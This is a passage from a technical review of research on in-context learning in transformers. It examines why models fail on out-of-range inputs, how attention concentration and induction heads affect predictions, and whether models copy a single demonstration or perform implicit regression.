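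The problem also occurs with ten-dimensional inputs. In a test with random neural networks as target functions, the relative error rose from 23 to 79 per cent when the labels were ten times as large, and to 77 per cent when the input range was only three times as wide.

### Boundary values

Part of the error comes from a limit on the output. *Re-examining learning linear functions in context* trained some models on inputs and coefficients between −5 and 5, so no training label could exceed $5 \times 5 + 5 = 30$. Given the function $f(x) = 9x$, the largest model's predictions followed the function until they reached about 30, then stayed near 30 for larger inputs. They levelled off in the same way at −30. Naim and colleagues called these limits boundary values and conjectured that the models memorise the extreme training labels.

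The later polynomial study traces the limit to the architecture. The model normalises the query position's final vector, then reads the prediction from it. As the section on norms explained, LayerNorm fixes a vector's length before applying a learned gain and shift. For a linear readout with weights $w$, this gives

$$|\hat y| \le \lVert w\rVert\,\big(\gamma_{\max}\sqrt d + \lVert\beta\rVert\big),$$

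where $\gamma_{\max}$ is the largest gain in absolute size and $\beta$ is the shift (a constant in the readout would simply be added). The right-hand side does not depend on the prompt. Such a model therefore cannot follow any non-constant polynomial over an unlimited range. Normalisation inside the layers does not impose this bound, because each layer adds its output to a running state that can keep growing.

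A model's limit can also lie well inside the range of its training labels. When nonlinear networks encoded the inputs and decoded the predictions, the degree-1 model's predictions settled at −0.39 for very large positive queries and at 0.15 for very large negative ones. Its training labels ranged from −2 to 2, so memorised extremes do not explain these values.

Naim and colleagues trained the degree-1 model without the final normalisation to test whether the bound was hiding a correct regression. Its predictions were no longer bounded, but its error at $\sigma = 10$ was 36, higher than the standard model's 27. Removing the normalisation from an already trained model produced an error of 434 even at $\sigma = 1$, but this result is less informative because the readout had been trained on normalised vectors.

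### Multiplying the labels

Multiplying every coefficient by $\alpha$ multiplies every label by $\alpha$. Least squares then multiplies its prediction by $\alpha$ too, a property called label-scale equivariance. Naim and colleagues measured it with the ratio

$$r(\alpha) = \frac{\text{mean } |\hat y| \text{ with labels multiplied by } \alpha}{\alpha \times \text{mean } |\hat y| \text{ with the original labels}}.$$

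Least squares and kernel ridge regression stayed close to $r = 1$. For the transformers, $r$ fell well below 1 as $\alpha$ grew, with or without final normalisation, so their predictions grew more slowly than the labels.

Copying passes this test, as regression does, because a copied label grows by the same factor as the original. So does any single head that computes its scores from the inputs and averages the labels, however concentrated its weights are. The failure must therefore involve something that the single-head model leaves out. In a full transformer, labels can change the scores, and they pass through normalisation and nonlinear layers before the output.

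Naim and colleagues tried two ways to build the property in. First, they divided the labels in each prompt by their scale, then multiplied the prediction by that scale. This helped at large $\sigma$ but raised the error at $\sigma = 1$ from 0.000009 to 0.10. Second, they had a 12-layer transformer compute 16 features from the inputs alone, and fitted the labels using ridge regression on those features. This hybrid's error grew from 0.0007 to 0.08 between $\sigma = 1$ and $\sigma = 10$, roughly the hundredfold increase that larger labels alone would cause. The hybrid is robust to larger coefficients because they don't change its features, but larger inputs would.

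Training on a wider range moves the failure to larger values but makes predictions less precise. For a model trained on inputs and coefficients between −10 and 10, the error was 0.13 at $\sigma = 1$ and 0.49 at $\sigma = 10$. With a training range of −100 to 100, the error was above 2,000 at every $\sigma$ tested, even though all these tests lay inside that range.

The failure can also occur when inputs are no larger in absolute value than those used in training. Naim and colleagues trained a model on inputs between 0 and 1 and tested it on inputs between −1 and 0. Its accuracy dropped sharply once the inputs became negative.

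### Measured score gaps and effective context

Naim and colleagues also measured attention directly in the degree-1 model, keeping the demonstrations within the training range and drawing the query from a range $\sigma$ times as wide. In the first layer, the gap between the two highest scores at the query position grew with $\sigma$. The effective context size, which is the effective number of examples computed over positions, fell to about 1.8 at $\sigma = 9$.

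A value of 1.8 indicates strong concentration, but it does not mean that the prediction depends on about two demonstrations, because the measurement counts tokens. Some of those tokens are inputs, which transfer no label in the first layer. The query can also attend to its own position, which contains no information about the function.

The figure is also an average over heads, prompts and test functions. An average of 1.8 could come from eight heads that each have an effective context of 1.8, or from seven heads with exactly 1 and one with 7.4. Later layers can then bring in labels that the first layer ignored. *Re-examining learning linear functions in context* includes an attention map for one last-layer head of an attention-only model, and its weights were nearly uniform over most of the prompt. Neither study measured label influence, which would show whether one demonstration dominated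 the output.

The error table and the attention measurements also cover different shifts. The table reports errors for larger coefficients with ordinary queries, while attention was measured for larger queries with ordinary coefficients. Attention concentrates when queries are larger, but this does not establish that it also concentrates when coefficients are larger. It may, because larger coefficients produce larger label tokens, which can change the attention scores, but this would have to be measured separately.

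### Attempts to repair the attention

If concentrated attention causes the errors, spreading the weights should reduce them. Naim and colleagues tested this by dividing all attention scores by a temperature $T$ in a trained model, and by training new models with other forms of attention. They ran these tests with larger coefficients. Two of the alternatives, sparsemax and entmax, can set small weights to zero.

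| Degree-1 model | $\sigma = 1$ | $\sigma = 5$ | $\sigma = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard softmax | 0.000009 | 4.29 | 27.1 |
| $T = 2$ after training | 0.0002 | 4.20 | 30.0 |
| $T = 20$ after training | 0.15 | 7.33 | 37.3 |
| $T = 10^6$ after training | 0.27 | 8.93 | 40.8 |
| Retrained with higher temperature | 0.000007 | 4.81 | 30.4 |
| Retrained with linear attention | 0.000009 | 3.47 | 29.7 |
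| Retrained with sparsemax | 0.0001 | 4.57 | 32.9 |
| Retrained with entmax | 0.000004 | 4.29 | 28.1 |
| No attention, averaged encodings | 0.00007 | 7.77 | 41.9 |

None of these changes restored accuracy. A temperature of a million makes attention practically uniform in every layer, and the error rose at every $\sigma$. Retraining with a higher temperature is a limited test because training can cancel the temperature by enlarging the key and query matrices.

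The linear-attention model is more informative because a larger score scale does not concentrate linear attention, yet this model failed in much the same way. The model in the last row has no attention or normalisation. It encodes each demonstration separately, averages the encodings and passes the average to a second network along with the query. It was very accurate in training conditions but worse than the standard transformer at $\sigma = 10$. The failure under larger coefficients therefore does not require concentrated attention.

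Concentration could still contribute to the errors of softmax models, especially when the query is out of range. Naim and colleagues measured concentration under one shift and tested the repairs under another, so the repair results do not rule this out. A direct test would flatten attention for out-of-range queries and measure both the label influences and the error.

### The effect of a very large query

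The same study analyses a single attention layer as the query grows without limit. Each token is a number $t$, which the model represents as $tW$ for a fixed vector $W$. The layer has no position codes, constant terms or normalisation, and the query position can attend to itself. For a query $x$, the scores in one head are

$$\alpha x x_j \quad\text{for context token } x_j, \qquad \alpha x^2 \quad\text{for the query itself},$$

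where $\alpha$ depends only on the head's weights. Context tokens here include both inputs and labels.

Suppose the prompt contains one demonstration with input 0.5 and label −0.8, and the query is 10. If $\alpha = 1$, the scores are 5 for the input, −8 for the label and 100 for the query itself. The head attends almost entirely to the query, so its output contains almost nothing from the demonstration. If $\alpha = -1$, the scores are −5, 8 and −100, and the head copies the label, but only because −0.8 is the smallest number in the context. If an input were the smallest number, the head would copy that input instead.

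Adding up all the heads gives

$$\text{output} = x\,a + b + (\text{terms that vanish as } x \text{ grows}),$$

where $b$ depends on the context but $a$ depends only on the model's weights and the number of context tokens. For a linear function, the correct prediction grows in proportion to the slope, which the demonstrations determine. This layer's output grows at the same rate whatever the slope is.

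This failure differs from copying one demonstration, because a copied label carries some information about the function in the prompt, while here the examples hardly affect the main part of the update. The attention weights can look the same in both cases, since a head that attends only to the query also has an effective context size of 1. Some of the drop to 1.8 may come from such heads.

The analysis also suggests why predictions converge to fixed values. As $x$ grows in magnitude, the direction of the vector at the query position approaches a fixed direction if $x$ is positive, or its opposite if $x$ is negative. If a final normalisation follows this layer, it removes the vector's length, so the readout approaches one limit for large positive queries and another for large negative ones. This derivation explains the observed pattern, but the trained models have 12 layers, position codes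 and normalisation before attention, so they may not follow the same steps.

### A scoring function that saturates more slowly

Naim, Bhar and colleagues (2025), in *Improving in-context learning with a better scoring function*, attribute more of the problem to the softmax. They argue that unusually large numbers raise one position's score so far above the rest that the other positions get almost no weight. They consider a lead of 4 typically sufficient, but the effect also depends on how many other positions there are. If 39 others all score exactly 4 lower, the top one gets only 58 per cent of the weight.

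Their clearest example comes from a task in which the model must decide whether every number in a sequence is positive. They trained the model on Gaussian numbers with standard deviation 1. When one test sequence contained the number 70, the last layer put nearly all its attention on that number, and the model wrongly classified the whole sequence as positive. The same model classified single large numbers correctly, so it could still recognise their signs. One position plausibly determined the answer here, although the positions in this task hold numbers to check rather than demonstrations of an unknown function.

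For linear functions, they also tested a prompt with one extreme demonstration. They drew the first input from a wider distribution and kept everything else as in training.

| Standard deviation of the first input | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00006 |
| 10 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 1.21 |
| 100 | 2.20 |

When the first input was drawn from a distribution with a standard deviation of 100, the model was about as inaccurate as always predicting zero, which had an error of 2.19 in the earlier study's tests with the same distributions. Least squares would make no error, because the extreme demonstration lies on the same line as the others. At a standard deviation of 10, the model kept most of its accuracy. One demonstration can therefore disrupt predictions for later queries, but without measurements of label influence, it is unclear whether the model copied that demonstration's label.

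The proposed remedy is scaled signed averaging, which gives the 2026 conference version its title, *SSA*. It replaces the exponential in attention with a power function:

$$a_i = \frac{f(s_i)}{\sum_j f(s_j)}, \qquad f(s) = \begin{cases}(1+bs)^m & s \ge 0,\\ (1+b|s|)^{-m} & s < 0.\end{cases}$$

In the regression models, each head learns its own $b$ and $m$. When the scores are positive, scaling them up concentrates the weights only up to a limit. With $b = 1$ and $m = 2$, scores of 1, 2 and 4 give the highest-scoring position 66 per cent of the weight. Multiplying the scores by five raises this to 74 per cent, and no multiplier can raise it above $16/21$, or 76 per cent. With softmax, multiplying by five raises that position's weight from 84 to 99.995 per cent.

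The slower growth makes it harder to select one example from a long prompt. With these settings, a position needs a score of 29 to get 90 per cent of the weight against a hundred others with score zero, while under softmax a lead of 6.8 is enough. SSA weights also depend on the scores themselves, not just their differences, so adding a constant to every score can change the weights.

Naim and colleagues report that SSA reduced errors in the positivity task for longer sequences and extreme values. It also reduced errors on linear functions with larger coefficients, but they show this gain in plots rather than in their table of alternatives. At ten times the training scale, that table lists an error of 45 for ordinary softmax and 60 to 104 for the alternatives, which include fixed temperatures, sparse attention and a half-and-half mixture of softmax and uniform heads. *Re-examining learning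 linear functions in context* reports a much higher error of 73.5 for a softmax model with the same size and training distribution. The size of SSA's gain is uncertain because these softmax baselines differ so much.

They also trained two language models with 114 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of web text. Compared with softmax, SSA lowered perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 21.9 to 19.7 on text from the training source and from 24.6 to 22.1 on Wikipedia. It raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, from 29 to 54 per cent. The softmax model scored close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, so a weak baseline may explain part of that gain. These results don't measure dependence on a single demonstration.

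SSA's gains on the regression task are evidence that the scoring function matters. They are weaker evidence that concentrated attention is the cause, because SSA changes more than the sharpness of attention and because linear attention and flattened softmax did not help. The polynomial study did not test SSA, so the two sets of results do not directly contradict each other. SSA still made substantial errors when both the inputs and the functions were far from those used in training.

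### Directions absent from training

A model can also fail when the test inputs have familiar sizes but point in new directions. Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, trained transformers on linear functions in 20 dimensions, with all training inputs confined to a random ten-dimensional subspace. They then tested the models on inputs from the orthogonal ten-dimensional subspace and on inputs from the whole space.

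The transformer was accurate on inputs from the training subspace and failed on inputs from the other, whereas least squares works equally well in either because it fits whatever inputs the prompt contains. When Hill and colleagues blended the two kinds of input, the transformer's error rose gradually with the share from the new subspace. Its predictions also differed from those of least squares restricted to the training subspace, so the model was not simply ignoring the new components. Confining the coefficient vectors to a subspace, instead of the inputs, gave very similar results.

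A likely reason is that training can leave part of the first layer at its random starting values, which least squares doesn't have. The first layer multiplies each input by a matrix, and the gradient for this matrix is a sum of terms proportional to the training inputs. Plain gradient descent therefore doesn't change how the matrix acts on a direction that never occurs in training.

Hill and colleagues detected the shift in the vectors just before the readout. For prompts from the training subspace, these vectors varied mainly along two directions, which were almost the same for every prompt. A statistical test based on these directions accepted 94 per cent of new prompts from the training subspace and 19 per cent from the other subspace. Prompts that matched the pattern also had lower errors. This correlation could help detect unfamiliar prompts, but it doesn't show that attention is the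 cause, and they did not measure whether any one demonstration dominated.

New directions do not always cause failure. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied regression with coefficient vectors drawn from low-dimensional subspaces and inputs drawn from the full space. They analysed a single linear attention layer, whose best solution combines one gradient step with a matrix that suppresses directions absent from the training coefficients.

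Suppose the training coefficients come from one subspace and the test coefficients come from another at an angle $\theta$ to it. In a long, noiseless prompt, the layer recovers only the part of the test coefficients that lies in the training subspace. The unexplained share of the label variance is then $\sin^2\theta$, or half at 45 degrees. If training instead alternates between two perpendicular subspaces, the matrix preserves both. The layer can then also recover coefficients from every subspace at an angle between them, although such coefficients have zero probability in training.

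Kwon and colleagues found the same pattern in a GPT-2 model. They trained it on multiples of three cosine functions, with one function per prompt, and it predicted mixtures of all three with negligible error. A model trained on only one of the cosines failed on the mixtures.

Naim and colleagues had less success with a similar scheme for straight lines. They trained a model on constant functions $a$ and on functions $bx$ separately, then tested it on $a + bx$ with coefficients in the training range. The error was 0.11, a quarter of the mean squared label, compared with 0.000009 after ordinary training. Training on several fixed combinations of $a$ and $bx$ reduced the error to 0.01. Neither study explains why covering each direction separately was enough for Kwon and colleagues' cosines but not for these lines.

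## Do language models rely on one similar demonstration?

In small regression models, researchers choose the numbers in the prompt and can raise or lower the score scale. In a language model, the score scale results from training on text and differs between heads and prompts. Which demonstration is closest to the query depends on how the model represents words. Much of the evidence on copying in language models comes from studies of induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier match in the text and copy what followed it.

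### How an induction head copies

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines these heads by their behaviour. If token A (a word or part of a word) came just before token B earlier in the text, and A now appears again, the head raises the probability of B. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, describe the process in three steps:

1. An attention head in an earlier layer records at each position which token came just before it.
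2. When A appears again, the induction head looks for a position with the record "A came before". That position holds B.
3. The head copies B from there, which makes the model more likely to predict B next.

The second step uses an ordinary softmax, so the head concentrates on one position only if that position's score is far enough above the others. In a prompt with demonstrations, matching a single token may not create that gap. In "maison = house, chat = cat, chien = dog, chat =", the last token is an equals sign, which comes before every label, so a head that matched only this token would spread its weight over all three labels. To select "cat", the scores must also depend on the word before the equals sign. If the query were "cheval", copying would fail however good the match, because the prompt doesn't contain "horse".

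Other heads can help an induction head select among several matches. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes heads that compare the contexts of earlier tokens. Disabling these heads made induction heads less accurate on synthetic sequences.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, measure induction with a sequence of 50 random tokens that appears twice. At each token of the second copy, they record the head's attention weight on the token that followed the first occurrence. The head's induction score is the average of these weights, so a head that always put all its attention on that token would score 1. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counts any head with a score above 0.3, so an induction head may still put most of its attention elsewhere. By this count, ordinary models with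 1.7 billion parameters had 13 to 15 induction heads on sequences of length 128. Their copying got worse as the distance to the repeated passage grew, even within the context length used in training, possibly because attention was spread over more positions.

### Few-shot accuracy without induction heads

Yin and Steinhardt disabled attention heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and tested the models on 19 language tasks, with ten demonstrations per prompt. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a summary of the task rather than a token to copy. To identify function-vector heads, they averaged each head's output over many correct prompts for a task, inserted this average into prompts with shuffled labels, and selected the heads whose average made the correct answer much more likely.

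Disabling induction heads lowered accuracy, but some of these heads also behaved like function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt therefore disabled induction heads while keeping the top 2 per cent of function-vector heads intact. In models above a billion parameters, this reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads. Disabling function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads intact still reduced accuracy substantially. The two types mattered about equally only in the smallest model.

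An earlier study, *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024), reached the opposite conclusion. Disabling induction heads reduced few-shot performance on pattern and language tasks, and blocking only their matching pattern reduced it by a similar amount or more. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that such studies credited induction heads with effects that came from heads with both functions.

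Function vectors also provide evidence against dependence on one label. When the labels in a prompt were shuffled, adding the averaged outputs of the top function-vector heads restored most of the lost accuracy in most of the models. The added vector is the same for every prompt of a task, so it can't contain the label of a particular demonstration. A model might still identify the task from a single demonstration, which this experiment doesn't test.

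Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, using a standard 3-billion-parameter model and two variants that copy or reuse layers. Disabling function-vector heads reduced few-shot scores more than disabling induction heads did in all three models. Disabling induction heads removed more of the benefit of a longer context when predicting ordinary text. The two variants relied more on induction heads than the standard model did, so the importance of these heads depends partly on how a model is built.

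Şahin and colleagues trained two 1-billion-parameter models on the same text, but for one of them they left out the loss on the 31.7 per cent of tokens that an induction head could predict. This model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66 per cent lower than the ordinary model's. On 34 tasks that call for a new answer rather than a copied one, such as naming a country's capital, it scored 19.5 per cent, compared with 20.6 per cent for the other.

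Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the correct one often appears in the prompt by chance. When Şahin and colleagues removed demonstrations that shared the query's answer, the ordinary model's accuracy fell to 15.1 per cent and the other model's rose to 22.1 per cent. Part of the ordinary model's accuracy therefore came from copying labels in the prompt. On three sentence-level tasks, its accuracy fell from 39.2 to 4.7 per cent. A model that chooses among the labels in the prompt would show such a drop whether it relied on one demonstration or several.

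Induction heads matter more when the task is a pattern. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that they have a causal role in pattern tasks in Llama-3.1-8B, although disabling just one had little effect. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) describe a second type of induction head that copies the meaning of whole words rather than the exact text. When they disabled the ordinary type, models paraphrased text instead of repeating it exactly.

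### A choice between copying and combining

When copying one demonstration and combining several give the same answer, accuracy doesn't show which the model did. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, built a task in which the answers differ. In each prompt, made-up words take endings according to size and number. In one example, "big" takes -or, "one" takes -um and "many" takes -nak. The prompt contains "big one", "small one" and "small many", and the model has to give the endings for "big many". Combining the rules gives -or-nak, while copying the endings of "big one" gives -or-um. The words and endings are new in every prompt, so the model can't recall them from training.

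Yang and colleagues compared the probabilities of the two answers:

$$P(\text{copy}) = \frac{p_{\text{copied}}}{p_{\text{copied}} + p_{\text{correct}}} .$$

| Model | $P(\text{copy})$ | Correct answer ranked first of four | Wrote the correct answer | Wrote the copied answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 0.91 | 3% | 1% | 13% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.80 | 7% | 3% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.58 | 11% | 1% | 3% |
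| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.09 | 86% | 43% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 0.09 | 84% | 54% | 2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.00 | 100% | 93% | 0% |

Of the 17 models tested, six had a $P(\text{copy})$ of at least 0.70, eight had at most 0.30 and three fell in between. Size doesn't explain the difference, since Pythia 12B preferred the copied answer and Qwen3 1.7B the correct one. Even a model with a high $P(\text{copy})$ may seldom copy. Pythia 410M wrote the copied answer in only 13 per cent of prompts, and more often it stopped after one ending or wrote another wrong combination.

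Yang and colleagues blocked attention from the answer position to selected words to find out which ones caused the preference. In Pythia 2.8B, the copied answer was typically about 8 times as likely as the correct one. Blocking the misleading ending in the closest demonstrations made the correct answer about 13 times as likely as the copied one. Qwen3 8B depended more on the query. The correct answer was normally thousands of times as likely as the copied one, but blocking the requested value ("many" in the example) made the copied answer about 4 times as likely as the correct one.

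Even the models that tended to copy did not strictly show that a single example dominated. The standard prompts demonstrated each combination twice, on different words, so the copied ending had two sources.

Reliance on the closest demonstrations can be a stage in training. Yang and colleagues tested intermediate versions of OLMo-2 7B and found that the requested value became more important than the misleading ending after 336 to 630 billion training tokens. The model ranked the correct answer first more often than chance only after about 1.5 trillion tokens, and wrote it in 15 per cent of prompts only after 3.6 trillion. Ten of the 17 training runs in the study never got above chance.

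Training on similar exercises can shorten this stage. When Yang and colleagues trained SmolLM2 1.7B further, they replaced 3 per cent of the text with synthetic documents containing such exercises, and $P(\text{copy})$ fell from 0.82 to nearly zero within 50 million tokens. They also tried suppressing the copying heads' attention to the misleading ending while training a smaller model, but that model still never wrote the correct answer.

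### Copies of the query and random labels

A stronger test of copying includes the query itself among the demonstrations, with a correct or incorrect label. Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022) did this in *Z-ICL*, using two early open models, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion), to classify product reviews as positive or negative. When the duplicate's label was wrong, GPT-J gave the same wrong label 74 per cent of the time, and GPT-NeoX 82 per cent. If the duplicate had had no effect, GPT-J would have given the wrong label only about 16 per cent of the time, since it classified 84 per cent of these reviews correctly with ordinary demonstrations.

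One demonstration clearly had a large influence here, but perhaps not through its label alone. The scoring method measured how likely the review's text was after each label, rather than how likely each label was after the text. The duplicate may therefore have influenced the prediction by making the same text easier to predict after the same label.

When the demonstrations were less similar to the query, their labels mattered surprisingly little. Min and colleagues found in 2022 that random labels hardly reduced classification accuracy, and Lyu and colleagues confirmed this for randomly chosen demonstrations. These are GPT-J's results on the product reviews:

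| Demonstrations | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 73% |
| Random training examples, correct labels | 84% |
| Random training examples, random labels | 82% |
| Random sentences from other text, random labels | 78% |
| Sentences from other text closest to the query, random labels | 62% |

If GPT-J had copied one label, or fitted a classifier to all of them, random labels would have reduced its accuracy to about 50 per cent. GPT-J must have relied largely on what it had learned in training, and the demonstrations probably helped by showing the format and the kind of text to expect. This result is equally strong evidence against dominance by one label and regression on all the labels.

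Labels mattered more when the inputs resembled the query. Putting random labels on the sentences closest to the query reduced accuracy below the level with no demonstrations. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a close match needs a much higher attention score than the other demonstrations to outweigh them, although Lyu and colleagues did not measure attention scores.

Later work with larger models found a clearer effect of labels. Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi (2024), in *Learning vs Retrieval*, asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B to predict insurance costs, used-car prices and students' chances of admission. Replacing the correct outputs in the demonstrations with random numbers consistently gave the worst predictions, and the effect was largest with 100 demonstrations. These were regression tasks, whereas Min and colleagues studied classification, so model size may not fully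 explain the difference.

Training also affects how closely a model follows labels. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned SmolLM2 1.7B on exercises that pair the definition of a term or label with a question about it. Accuracy on a question-classification task with made-up labels was 17.6 percentage points higher than after fine-tuning on the original documents. $P(\text{copy})$ on the word-ending task did not change, so a model can get better at following labels without changing how much it relies on the closest demonstration.

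### Comparisons with regression and nearest neighbours

A language model can also predict a number from general knowledge. For example, it may be able to estimate a used car's price without learning anything from the demonstrations. Nafar and colleagues tested this by replacing feature names such as "mileage" with "Feature 1". The models still predicted better than a guess of the dataset's average would, so they learned something from the numbers. They predicted even better with the real names, which suggests that they combined the demonstrations with knowledge from training.

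*From Words to Numbers* (Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues, 2024) removed most of this knowledge by using synthetic data. Each of 12 language models received 50 examples, with generic names for the inputs and output. In one task, the output was a linear function of only one of the three inputs. The table adds rough calculations for copying, based on the distribution of the inputs and coefficients.

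| Predictor | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.12 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.14 |
| GPT-4 | 2.26 |
| Gradient boosting | 2.58 |
| Copying the example closest in the relevant variable (calculated) | About 3 |
| Random forest | 5.32 |
| Copying the example closest in all three variables (calculated) | About 15 |

Claude 3 Opus was about 20 times as accurate as even the better form of copying, so it must have combined several examples. GPT-4's error was similar to the error from copying the example nearest in the relevant variable. But even that strategy requires more than one example, because one isn't enough to identify which variable matters.

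*The Alchemy of Thought* (Narnoli and Surdeanu, 2026) compares GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-7B-Chat on text classification with a nearest-neighbour classifier and logistic regression, a linear classifier that the paper uses to represent gradient descent. For each query, every method received the same training examples, the ones most similar to the query. The language models agreed slightly more often with the nearest-neighbour classifier than with logistic regression.

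This doesn't mean that the models copied the closest example. The nearest-neighbour classifier took a majority vote of the demonstrations in the prompt, so each of 20 demonstrations had an equal vote. It copied a single label only when the prompt contained one demonstration. The table compares the classifier's accuracy with the range for the three language models.

| Dataset | Copying the only label | Language models, 1 demonstration | Majority vote of 20 | Language models, 20 demonstrations |
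|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0.85 | 0.83–0.85 | 0.88 | 0.88–0.89 |
| News Category | 0.80 | 0.73–0.86 | 0.82 | 0.82–0.87 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.68 | 0.80–0.94 | 0.73 | 0.92–0.93 |
| SemEval-2019 (offensive posts) | 0.39 | 0.49–0.58 | 0.48 | 0.57–0.73 |

Even with one demonstration, the language models were much more accurate on the film reviews than copying its label would be, so they weren't simply copying. On AG News, copying the label and recognizing the article's topic would explain their accuracy equally well. Narnoli and Surdeanu found more agreement between the language models and the simple classifiers when the demonstrations were more relevant to the query. They suggest that language models fall back on knowledge from training when the demonstrations are less relevant.

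### Why thousands of demonstrations help

More demonstrations could improve predictions because the model averages over more labels or because a longer prompt is more likely to contain a close match. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, studied this question mainly with 7-billion-parameter models and up to about 2,000 demonstrations. For a version of Llama 2 with an 80,000-token context window, increasing the demonstrations from 10 to 1,000 raised average accuracy on five classification datasets by 36.8 percentage points.

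They also compared random demonstrations with ones selected for each query by keyword search. On Banking-77, a set of customer requests with 77 labels, keyword search improved accuracy by 51.5 points with one demonstration but by only 4.9 points with 1,500. This is partly because a single random demonstration has the correct label only about once in 77 prompts, while 1,500 random demonstrations include about 20 that do.

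Bertsch and colleagues hypothesise that attention mainly selects relevant examples instead of building a complex decision rule from all of them. To test this, they restricted each demonstration's attention to a small part of the prompt and let only the query attend to everything. Accuracy barely changed, so the model didn't need to combine information across distant demonstrations before processing the query. But the query could still pool the 20 or so relevant labels, as a kernel smoother does, so the result doesn't show that the model relied on only one demonstration.

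Another result from Bertsch and colleagues suggests that the model doesn't look up demonstrations in isolation. On a dataset with 151 labels, sorting 1,169 demonstrations by label reduced accuracy by 25.7 points. If the model looked up each demonstration separately, it shouldn't matter which ones are next to each other. The researchers suggest that demonstrations are more useful when the model reads them near others with different labels.

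The need for a close match also depends on the task. Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024), in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, separate tasks where the most similar examples are enough from tasks that require understanding all the examples. The best of the 12 models they tested performed well on the first group with prompts of up to 64,000 tokens, but many models got much worse on the second group at only 16,000 tokens.

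### The influence of individual demonstrations

Nguyen and Wong (2023), in *In-context Example Selection with Influences*, measured how much individual demonstrations affect accuracy. They built prompts from random subsets of 400 labelled examples. An example's influence was the average accuracy of prompts with it minus the average accuracy of those without it. With LLaMA-13B, prompts made from the most helpful examples were up to 16.3 per cent more accurate than those made from the least helpful.

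These scores can't show whether a single example dominates a prediction, because they average over 200 queries. If one example determined the answers to two queries and had no effect on the others, its influence score would be at most one percentage point.

For each query, Yang and colleagues chose separately which demonstrations to delete. The table shows how the deletions changed the odds of the correct answer relative to the copied one. These figures are converted from average changes in log probability.

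| Deleted demonstrations | Odds in Pythia 2.8B | Odds in Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| The two closest to the query | × 27 | × 0.8 |
| Two that define the correct second ending | × 0.4 | × 0.2 |
| Two unrelated ones | × 1.05 | × 0.6 |

In Pythia 2.8B, the two closest demonstrations had far more effect than the others. In Qwen3 8B, the initial odds were about 8,000 to 1, so none of these deletions came close to changing its preference. This doesn't prove that each demonstration had little influence, because other lines in the prompt also showed the correct ending, as with duplicates.

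None of these studies measured how much each demonstration's label in a prompt affects the prediction, which is necessary to test whether a single example dominates. Swapping each label in turn, as suggested earlier, would take only 21 runs for a prompt with 20 demonstrations and two possible labels. Researchers would need the model's output probabilities but not its weights.

The experiments above that blocked attention or disabled heads used models with at most 20 billion parameters. The larger models in the regression experiments, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, date from 2023 and 2024. It is therefore still unknown how often one demonstration dominates a prediction in the leading models of 2026.

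## Does dominance by one example count against an implicit learning algorithm?

Suppose researchers found that one demonstration often dominates a model's predictions. Whether this would refute implicit regression depends on the version of the hypothesis, because the literature contains three different claims:

- The existence claim: with some choice of weights, a transformer carries out a regression method on its demonstrations.
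- The training claim: training on regression prompts leads to such weights.
- The language-model claim: models trained on ordinary text also learn from demonstrations in this way.

Dominance has no bearing on the existence claim, which concerns only what is possible. It could count against the other two.

### Weights that carry out a regression

Akyürek and colleagues proved the existence claim by construction. They showed that a single transformer layer can move numbers between positions, multiply matrices, divide, or apply a linear map and add a constant. A fixed number of these layers can perform one gradient step on one demonstration, using vectors whose length grows in proportion to the input dimension $d$.

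They also constructed a step towards the exact ridge solution, which requires the inverse of $X^\top X + \lambda I$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty. The Sherman–Morrison formula updates an inverse when a demonstration with input $x_i$ joins the dataset:

$$(A + x_i x_i^\top)^{-1} = A^{-1} - \frac{A^{-1}x_i x_i^\top A^{-1}}{1 + x_i^\top A^{-1} x_i}.$$

Starting from $A = \lambda I$ and applying the formula once per demonstration gives the full inverse. The transformer's vectors must hold a $d \times d$ matrix, so their length grows as $d^2$. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) gives a construction for the whole ridge regression, to any desired precision.

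Von Oswald and colleagues' gradient-step construction also supports the existence claim. None of these proofs shows that training would find the weights, and Akyürek and colleagues acknowledge this about their own.

### What training on regression prompts produces

To test the training claim, Akyürek and colleagues trained a 16-layer transformer on noiseless linear functions in eight dimensions and compared its predictions with those of textbook methods. The average squared difference from least squares, divided by the dimension, was below 0.01 for almost any number of demonstrations. Averaging the labels of the three nearest demonstrations matched the model's predictions much less closely. With fewer than eight demonstrations, the model's predictions agreed with those of the shortest coefficient vector that fits the data, which least squares conventionally uses.

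With noisy labels, the best ridge penalty is the noise variance divided by the variance of the coefficients. At the highest noise level, where this ratio was 4/9, the squared difference between the trained model and ridge regression with that penalty was 0.00006, compared with 0.004 between the model and least squares. The model had therefore learned the right amount of shrinkage as well as a good linear fit.

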